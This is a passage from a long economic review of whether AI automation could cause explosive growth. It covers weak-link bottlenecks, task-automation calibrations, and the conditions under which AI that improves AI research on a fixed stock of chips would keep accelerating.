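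The estimate of 5 may also be too high because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, while computers became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If a tenth of chip companies' research spending went on computers, and the computing power a given sum could buy rose by 35% a year, then research effort grew by about 10% a year instead of 6.7%. That lowers r_H from 5 to about 3.4 and raises the threshold for equal automation from 13% to 17%. The estimate may therefore credit human researchers with some progress that came from their computers, and the model would count that contribution twice when it adds AI.

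### Why past automation has not caused an explosion

If a little over 13% is enough, it is puzzling that two centuries of automation have not crossed the threshold. Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe how farming went from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. At that rate, machines would take on 13% of the work people do in about seven years. They call this measurement "heroic" because they made it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, but even at a quarter of that rate it would take less than 30 years. Princeton's summary (2026) reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

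In the model, part of the answer is that most of the machines that replaced people, such as steam engines, did not run on chips and so could not benefit from better software. When AI or any other machine gains nothing from progress in software and chips, only the terms for production and other research remain, and the threshold is 65%. Only automation by computers would count towards the 13%, and that began much later.

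This answer works less well for chip design. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and according to the model, automating just over 20% of chip research would be enough to cause an explosion. Yet the number of transistors per chip grew at a steady rate while research effort grew 18-fold. Either computers took over less than a fifth of the work, or r_H is lower than 5, or new kinds of work for human designers appeared as fast as computers took over the old ones.

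Another possible answer is that the economy crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. Near the threshold, according to the paper's summary, output could take many decades to reach infinity. But growth should have been rising in the meantime, and American productivity growth has slowed since the 1930s. For this answer to be right, some other change would have to have offset the acceleration.

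The split of income between workers and owners of capital is a more direct test. In the model, automating 13% of production work raises capital's share of income from 40% to 48%. The actual share has stayed roughly constant, which in the model implies almost no net automation. New tasks for people could explain this, and so could automated work taking a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper. Aghion and colleagues show that when spending shifts in this way, growth can stay balanced and capital's share can stay well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

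Both explanations fit the past, but the simple model that gives the 13% includes neither. If the same forces offset automation by AI, AI could take over far more than 13% of today's tasks without an explosion. But new tasks would offset it only if people did them. A tractor could not do the office jobs that former farm workers moved into, but an AI able to do most kinds of work might also take over the new tasks as they appeared.

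## Tasks that AI cannot do

The conditions for explosive growth in the last two sections assume that each task keeps a fixed share of spending, however cheap it becomes. Very fast progress at some tasks can then make up for slow progress at the rest. If tasks can't replace one another so easily, even a small amount of work left to people could hold back the whole economy.

### How easily one task replaces another

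The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people substitute one task for another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case that the earlier models use, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so the task's share of spending doesn't change. If σ is below 1, the quantity rises by less than the price falls, so a task takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper.

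Suppose output requires two equally important tasks, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the amounts of each. The standard equation for output is

Y = [½ Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, all the exponents are −1, and the equation becomes

Y = 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

The average speed of a journey in two equal stretches follows the same equation. Someone who covers the first stretch in no time still has to travel the second, so their average speed is only twice their speed on the second stretch. Similarly, if Y₁ becomes infinite, the term 1/Y₁ becomes zero and output is 2Y₂.

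The table gives output when task 1 increases and task 2 stays the same, starting from one unit of each.

| σ | 10 times as much of task 1 | 100 times as much | An infinite amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | infinite |

With σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase already brings almost all of the possible gain. Economists call tasks like the second one weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones gives the example of a single faulty seal destroying the space shuttle Challenger.

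### Doing part of the economy's work infinitely well

The same equation works for any number of tasks, with one term in the bracket for each. In competitive markets, a task's share of spending equals its share of the sum in the bracket. Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of spending. If σ is below one, the exponent on each task is negative, so the terms for these tasks fall to zero and the sum shrinks to a fraction 1−s of its old size. Output is the sum raised to another negative power, σ/(σ−1), so it rises by a factor of

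(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) applies this formula to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half of labour income, or a third of GDP. The last column of the table adds a case where machines do 95% of the economy's work infinitely well.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (one-third) | Nearly everything (95%) |
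|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

So at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy only 2% richer. Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 50%, or by 19% if σ is 0.3. (Jones and Tonetti print 18%.)

The formula probably understates the gains, because it holds the amount of every other task fixed. People who no longer had to do cognitive work could move to the remaining human tasks. If they were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, the labour available for them would double. At σ = 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%, and people would invest part of the increase in more capital.

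σ matters more than anything else in the table, but economists know its value only roughly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Those studies give an average of 0.3 in one review and values between 0.4 and 0.7 in more recent work. These estimates should be higher than σ, because they also include firms moving whole tasks from people to machines when wages rise.

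Spending on computers is further evidence that σ is below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ were above one, falling prices should have kept pushing the share up. The earlier rise may mean that businesses were finding new uses for computers faster than computers got cheaper.

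### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain the past. In their model, a firm gives each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. It automates a task at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task while a person would have improved only slowly. This leads to an equation for growth in total factor productivity:

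TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (g_machines − g_people)

The two rates in brackets are how fast machines and people improve at their tasks. Baseline growth is the rate at which people improve plus the rate of any improvement that affects all tasks.

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to search the literature for each industry. They had it list at least a hundred essential tasks per industry that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did an average of 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

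As machines take over tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer of them. With σ at 0.3, this alone would raise labour productivity by 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4% a year. From 1950 to 2023, labour productivity, measured by how much technology multiplies labour, actually rose 2.3% a year. This leaves almost no growth to attribute to people getting better at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that this baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital's share at 35%, that difference accounts for all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP.

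They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The estimate in Princeton's February summary was around half.

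These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, baseline growth could have been as high as 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth. The data would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The results also depend on σ. At σ = 0.1, the loss from stopping automation is at least 57% instead of 87%. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms couldn't use them for anything new, which seems unlikely.

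### How fast the remaining human tasks must disappear

If weak links limit output, future growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. Let h be the share of tasks left to people, and suppose machines do all the others infinitely well. L workers then spread over a fraction h of the tasks, which gives L/h workers per unit of tasks. If all tasks count equally, output is

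Y = q L h^(−1/(1−σ))

where q is how much one person gets done. This is a ceiling on output, and better machines can't raise it unless they take over more tasks. At σ = 0.3, halving h raises the ceiling 2.7-fold.

If h falls by x percent a year, the ceiling on output per person grows at

g_q + x/(1−σ)

Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. If machines also keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as they have in the past, the ceiling rises by 2.9% a year. To sustain growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining tasks every year, or half of them roughly every three years.

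Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines can never do some of them, h stops falling and growth eventually drops to the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If machines can do every task, h reaches zero, human labour drops out of production, and growth explodes. If h keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, growth may settle at a constant rate or explode, depending on how fast h shrinks.

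Davidson and colleagues, whose model of software and chips produced a singularity within six years, argue that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The ceiling implies a minimum speed. For output per person to become infinite at some date, h must fall to zero by that date, unless people themselves become infinitely productive. If income is proportional to 1/(time remaining), it grows at 10% a year when ten years remain and 100% a year when one year remains. With σ = 0.3 and q constant, machines would have to be taking over the remaining tasks at a rate of at least 7% a year with ten years left and 70% a year with one year left.

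This condition is demanding. In the six-year simulation, people still do 95% of their present work outside software research, yet output becomes infinite because the simulation has no weak links. With weak links, output could become infinite in that time only if machines took over every essential task. Growth could still become very fast if the condition were not fully met, but only while h kept falling quickly.

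### Slow and fast simulations

Automation could speed up by itself if it leads to more research and the research leads to more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, society spends a fixed share of output on research, and the returns to research, r, are one-third. Suppose that each 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and lets machines take over η percent of the tasks that people still do. If output rises by 1%, ideas eventually rise by r percent. Income per person then rises by Φ percent, where

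Φ = r [0.5 + η/(1−σ)]

If Φ is above one, each round of this feedback is larger than the one before, and growth is explosive. With r at one-third and σ at 0.3, that requires η above 1.75, meaning that a 1% rise in ideas has to automate more than 1.75% of the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti write Φ in terms of capital's share of income, but their version is equivalent to this one on a balanced growth path.

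In one run of the model, AI continues the historical pattern for American business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| η | 1.65 | 4.0 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
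| In the long run, if h approaches zero | 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

In the slow simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2% a year, even though the growth limit is 19% a year. On a balanced path, growth per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, here 1% a year. Growth rises towards the limit very slowly because people still do some essential tasks. For the next 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

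Because Φ is so close to one, a small change in the parameters can change the long-run result. If η were 1.8 instead of 1.65, growth would eventually explode, although the next few decades would look much the same. In the fast simulation, growth still explodes after changes of that size, but not if there is a small share of tasks that machines can never do. In that case, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, as in the slow simulation.

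The fast simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American rate. It shows that even an explosion with a Φ of two can take about forty years, though its dates are not a forecast. The numbers are still changing, and slides by Charles Jones from May 2026 give growth of 13% for 2040 in the fast case.

### Objections to the calibration

Some critics accept the idea of weak links but doubt that past data can show how long they will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier draft, but the March version keeps the features it criticises. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together. In practice, improvements are worth most in the tasks that hold back output, so companies have a strong reason to direct research at those tasks. This would raise η above its historical value.

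Coey also doubts that the equation for research will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Either change would raise r. At the historical η of 1.65, Φ passes one if r rises from 0.33 to just above 0.35. A small change in research would therefore be enough to overturn the long-run result, but it would have little effect on the forecast for 2075.

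Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This seems to be a smaller change than it sounds, because in Jones and Tonetti's model an AI system that does a person's job already counts as capital, and society can build more of it. The forecast would change if digital workers could take over the remaining tasks sooner.

A more basic objection is that the model assumes either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine is no help to a person until it replaces them. Coey points out that people often use AI as a tool. For example, a kindergarten teacher with a good AI assistant might manage a larger class. Progress in AI would then raise q, and the ceiling on output could rise quickly even if h stayed the same. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and has not built one with these changes.

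Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) largely accepts the model but disputes the dates. The blogger expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This holds for the ceiling derived above, because machines can be built for the slowest tasks as well as the fastest. But another input could become the weak link, and the blogger expects energy to do so after 2030.

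The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon machines will do the last essential human tasks. Rapid progress on computer-based work is only indirect evidence about robots, and Jones and Tonetti's long historical average is only indirect evidence about AI that can learn many tasks at once, so neither is enough to predict when a machine will be able to rewire an old house.

### Weak links in research

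Research consists of tasks too, and AI is better at some than at others. Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how much the tasks left to people could slow research down.

In this model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to labour, and the remaining third goes to machines and other inputs. If machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, progress would be 1.5 times as fast by the earlier formula, using σ = 0.5 as in the other examples. The laboratory would also no longer have to spend a third of its budget on those tasks, so it could spend 1.5 times as much on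 the others. Together, the two effects would make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

Even that is optimistic, because much of the spending is on microscopes, particle accelerators, materials and buildings, which AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, infinite productivity at them makes research 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over researchers' own tasks. The table gives the initial effect of infinite productivity in each case. The last column converts that effect into a long-run gain in technology, using the returns to research for the American economy (r = 0.32, with λ = 1).

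| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Speed of research at first | Level of technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 1.44 times | 1.12 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2.25 times | 1.3 times |
| All of these and 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| All of these and 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times | 5.7 times |

If AI cannot do the last 10% of researchers' tasks, research cannot become infinitely fast, even if AI does the rest perfectly. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up research tenfold, which would require it to take over at least 53% of researchers' tasks. Unless research effort keeps growing, most of the speed-up then fades as ideas get harder to find, leaving a higher level of technology rather than permanently faster growth.

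In many fields, testing ideas is likely to be a weak link. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. In biomedicine, Google's Co-Scientist uses AI agents to debate and rank hypotheses, but according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

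AI could take over more of the choice of which experiments to run. Shortening the experiments would be harder, since cells take time to grow and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see what happens to patients. Chips are a bottleneck in AI research because testing new algorithms requires them.

How much AI can do varies between fields and between stages of a project. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where surprising observations are rare. They find that AI helps strongly with design, as AlphaFold does by predicting the shapes of proteins, but more subtly with choosing questions. They assume that human judgement is indispensable for some tasks, but their model does not show this.

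### Mathematics, where there is nothing to test in a laboratory

Benjamin Jones expected that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, and gave pure mathematics as an example. A proof needs no cell cultures or particle accelerators, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language.

Checking could still become a weak link if AI wrote proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. But mathematicians can prevent this by having AI write the proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Drug companies have no comparable way to avoid clinical trials.

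Pure mathematics receives only a small part of the world's research spending. The formula for weak links implies that even unlimited progress in pure mathematics would do little for research as a whole, unless the new mathematics made other fields more productive or the same AI could take over those fields' slowest tasks.

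## AI that improves AI on a fixed stock of chips

Almost all AI research happens on computers, so people can use a better training method without first building a factory or running a clinical trial. If AI can find such methods, the models trained with them may be better at finding the next ones. In a software-only loop, this process continues while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay the same.

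The software-only loop can run without an economy-wide acceleration, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate of output, and it might not cause one. AI software could improve faster and faster inside a few companies while the rest of the economy grew at 2% a year. The model of Davidson and colleagues also includes feedback through chip design and output, but the software-only loop keeps only the model's term for software research, f_S r_S.

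A fixed stock of chips must be divided among training new models, running existing models as researchers, and testing ideas in experiments. Economists who study AI that improves AI focus on different uses of the chips, which is one reason their answers differ.

### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assume that AI already does all AI research. If doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then progress speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above one, as with Good's self-improving machine. Estimates of r for software fall both above and below one.

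Progress could speed up quickly. A calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. In both cases, progress would stop speeding up once software came close enough to its limits for r to fall below one.

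People still do much of AI research, so this condition can't show whether the loop is already strong enough to keep itself going.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop in a way that also covers AI that only helps human researchers. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI models, higher capability raises research effort, and more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Let ε_C be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and ε_R the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if

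r ε_R ε_C > 1

If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by ε_C percent and research effort by ε_R ε_C percent, which eventually makes algorithms another r ε_R ε_C percent more efficient. If this further gain is more than 1%, each round adds more than the last, and progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which lets researchers compare models that took different tests. One point is a small step, the amount by which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude Opus 4.7.

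Past models gained about 4.5 points each time their training compute doubled. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling the compute, which makes ε_C 6.5 when capability is the exponential of the index. They set r at one, so research effort must double whenever algorithmic efficiency does. It therefore has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index. (With compounding, the threshold is closer to 17%.)

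Nobody has measured how much research effort rises per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no help in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about four.

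Staff would have had to become about ten times as productive, rather than four times, to reach the threshold. At 9%, the product in the condition is 0.56, so the loop amplifies progress but can't sustain it. Suppose that the company stopped adding people and chips today, that λ is 1 and that algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would then halve in 25 months with the loop, compared with 11 months without it.

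### How far to trust the 9%

The estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller than its staff reported. The survey also asked about people's own output, but research also needs chips to run experiments. Finally, the calculation combines figures for two different models, since the fourfold gain was for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

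But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising because AI now does more of the work. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models was much use for research.

A second way to estimate the response is to look at spending. If a company spends its research budget well, 1% more AI researchers raise research effort by S percent, where S is the fraction of the budget spent on running them. Estimates from 2023 imply that a one-point rise in the index has the same effect as adding 15–30% more AI researchers. Each point therefore raises research effort by 0.15 S to 0.3 S, so the loop can reach the threshold only if S is at least a half. No company publishes S. It was probably still low in mid-2026,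 but it must have been rising quickly at OpenAI, where the share of research compute used for internal coding had just grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It equals 1/(6.5 r), and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The threshold would fall to 13% at the low end of that range and to 8% at the high end, where the loop would already be just strong enough. If recent training methods work well only with ever more compute, ε_C would be lower on a fixed stock of chips, and the threshold would be higher.

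Even a loop that passed the threshold might soon fall back below it. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double.

Similar evidence comes from an experiment in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose.

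### More tasks and cheaper AI researchers

A single measure of capability hides a problem with the standard model of research, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

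Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. AI can become able to do more of the tasks (capability), or the same chips can do more work on the tasks that AI already does (efficiency). Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and X the amount of work the chips can do, measured in human researchers. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

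h = A^(−μ)

X = c Z A^η

Z is the fixed stock of chips and c is a constant. The exponent μ measures how fast AI takes over tasks as technology improves, and η measures how fast each chip's research output rises.

With L human researchers, research effort can't exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI researchers. It also can't exceed L h^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks and is below one. This second ceiling is the one from the weak-links model, with research in place of output.

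Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 3,000 more. Once AI can do 75% of the tasks, the chips are fully used, so learning to do the rest adds nothing and the total stays at the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. If the chips could instead do unlimited work but only on half of the tasks, the need for people to do the other half would limit research to about six times its level without AI. This assumes σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

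As technology improves, L + X eventually grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling set by human tasks in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The lower ceiling determines research effort in the long run. Since the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ A^(−β), it keeps rising only if both ceilings rise fast enough to outweigh β:

r η > 1 and r μ/(1−σ) > 1

In words, doubling all the research done so far must more than double the work the chips can do. It must also more than double the amount of research that would be possible if chips could do unlimited work. Very fast progress on one of these can't make up for falling short on the other.

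To estimate the efficiency return, r η, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Together they imply that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew 2.4-fold.

The capability return, r μ/(1−σ), is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work.

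| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of simulations above one | 56% | 85% |

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the range of published estimates. In 49% of them, both returns were above one, so progress kept accelerating. In another 37%, only the return to efficiency was too low. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability that progress will keep accelerating, because it depends on which estimates went into the simulations.

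The capability return may be less certain than it looks. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of AI research work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At that pace, AI would take over about half of the remaining work in a year, whereas Tadepalli's central inputs imply 92%, counting progress from both software and compute. Using the slower pace in the formula lowers the capability return to just below one. Five months at one company is weak evidence, and staff may still be doing tasks that AI could do, but it is too early to treat efficiency as the only obstacle.

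### Why the two calculations differ

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is well below the threshold, while Tadepalli's central estimates put it just above. Yet their figures for the returns to research are close, at 1 in one paper and 1.07 (for efficiency) in the other.

Most of the gap arises because they apply the test at different stages of automation. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of another 100. Doubling the AI raises the total work done by 9%. If the AI did the work of 100,000 people, doubling it would nearly double the total, provided it could do enough of the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response to better AI when people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli's conditions describe the response once technology has improved so much that people do hardly any of the tasks. The loop can therefore be too weak today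 but become strong enough later.

Cunningham and colleagues rely on what staff say about their own productivity, while Tadepalli relies on past trends in efficiency and time horizons, which have to continue for the result to hold. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so 49% is too high if experiments hold research back.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A better researcher might choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible using σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute for experiments. They consider AI that can replace human researchers completely, so the number of researchers can grow while the chips for experiments stay fixed.

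If σ is above one, extra researchers can make up for the lack of chips, and the loop explodes when r is above one. If σ is exactly one, r has to be larger, for example above three if experiments account for two-thirds of research effort. If σ is below one, the fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

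Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ using total research compute and got 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily. They then assumed that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Since those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as compute got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

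More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem in this version. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also raise the standard of the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments that can be run near that standard stays the same.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year implies a ratio of nine instead. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio were constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed over the years. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill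 and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of one.

Much depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions. If they could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But that would be a one-off gain, and to keep the loop going when σ is below one, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

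### How much faster AI companies work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, and the most striking ones measure activity. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in mid-August AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were also at a record high, partly because the company had more chips.

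These figures do not mean that research is several times as fast. Over the six months before OpenAI's report, a person still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. Agents did little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, as the hardest tasks to automate take up more of researchers' time.

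Anthropic's estimate of AI's overall effect on its research is much lower than its staff's estimate of the effect on their own output. According to Benzinga (2026), which reported on the company's August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even if research speed had doubled over the 16 points in the earlier calculation, the gain would be only 4.4% per point, less than a third of the threshold. But Anthropic had become less confident in its judgement, because its models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

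AI has also improved at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice about how to proceed, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This shows that the models improved, but not that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had chosen poorly.

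In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the models were well below its human researchers and that their effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. METR (2026) found their successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

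Outsiders have little other evidence. METR had access to much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI is improving fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. It is much easier to test whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher than whether a business plan is sound. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

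The software-only loop needs only narrow capabilities. Whether broad capabilities also speed up depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. That gain may change, and data could be one reason. AI can learn to write faster code by trying millions of versions and timing them, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 15% faster, but each further 1% improvement then adds 19% less to broad capabilities. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by 7% with each doubling, since 1.15 × 0.81 is 0.93. If a 1% improvement in algorithms initially raises broad capabilities by 1%, they never rise more than about 28-fold, even though algorithmic efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. A 28-fold rise could still transform the economy, but it would not permanently raise the growth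 rate.

Economic output may respond even less than AI's broad capabilities. Even if those capabilities accelerated, businesses would still have to adopt the new systems, and physical work, construction and regulation could take as long as before. If output is limited by weak links, the tasks where productivity is lowest, even infinitely productive software would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. A lasting rise in growth would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

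But narrow improvement may lead to broad improvement. AI that works only on its own algorithms might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would make it much easier to teach AI kinds of work that have little data.

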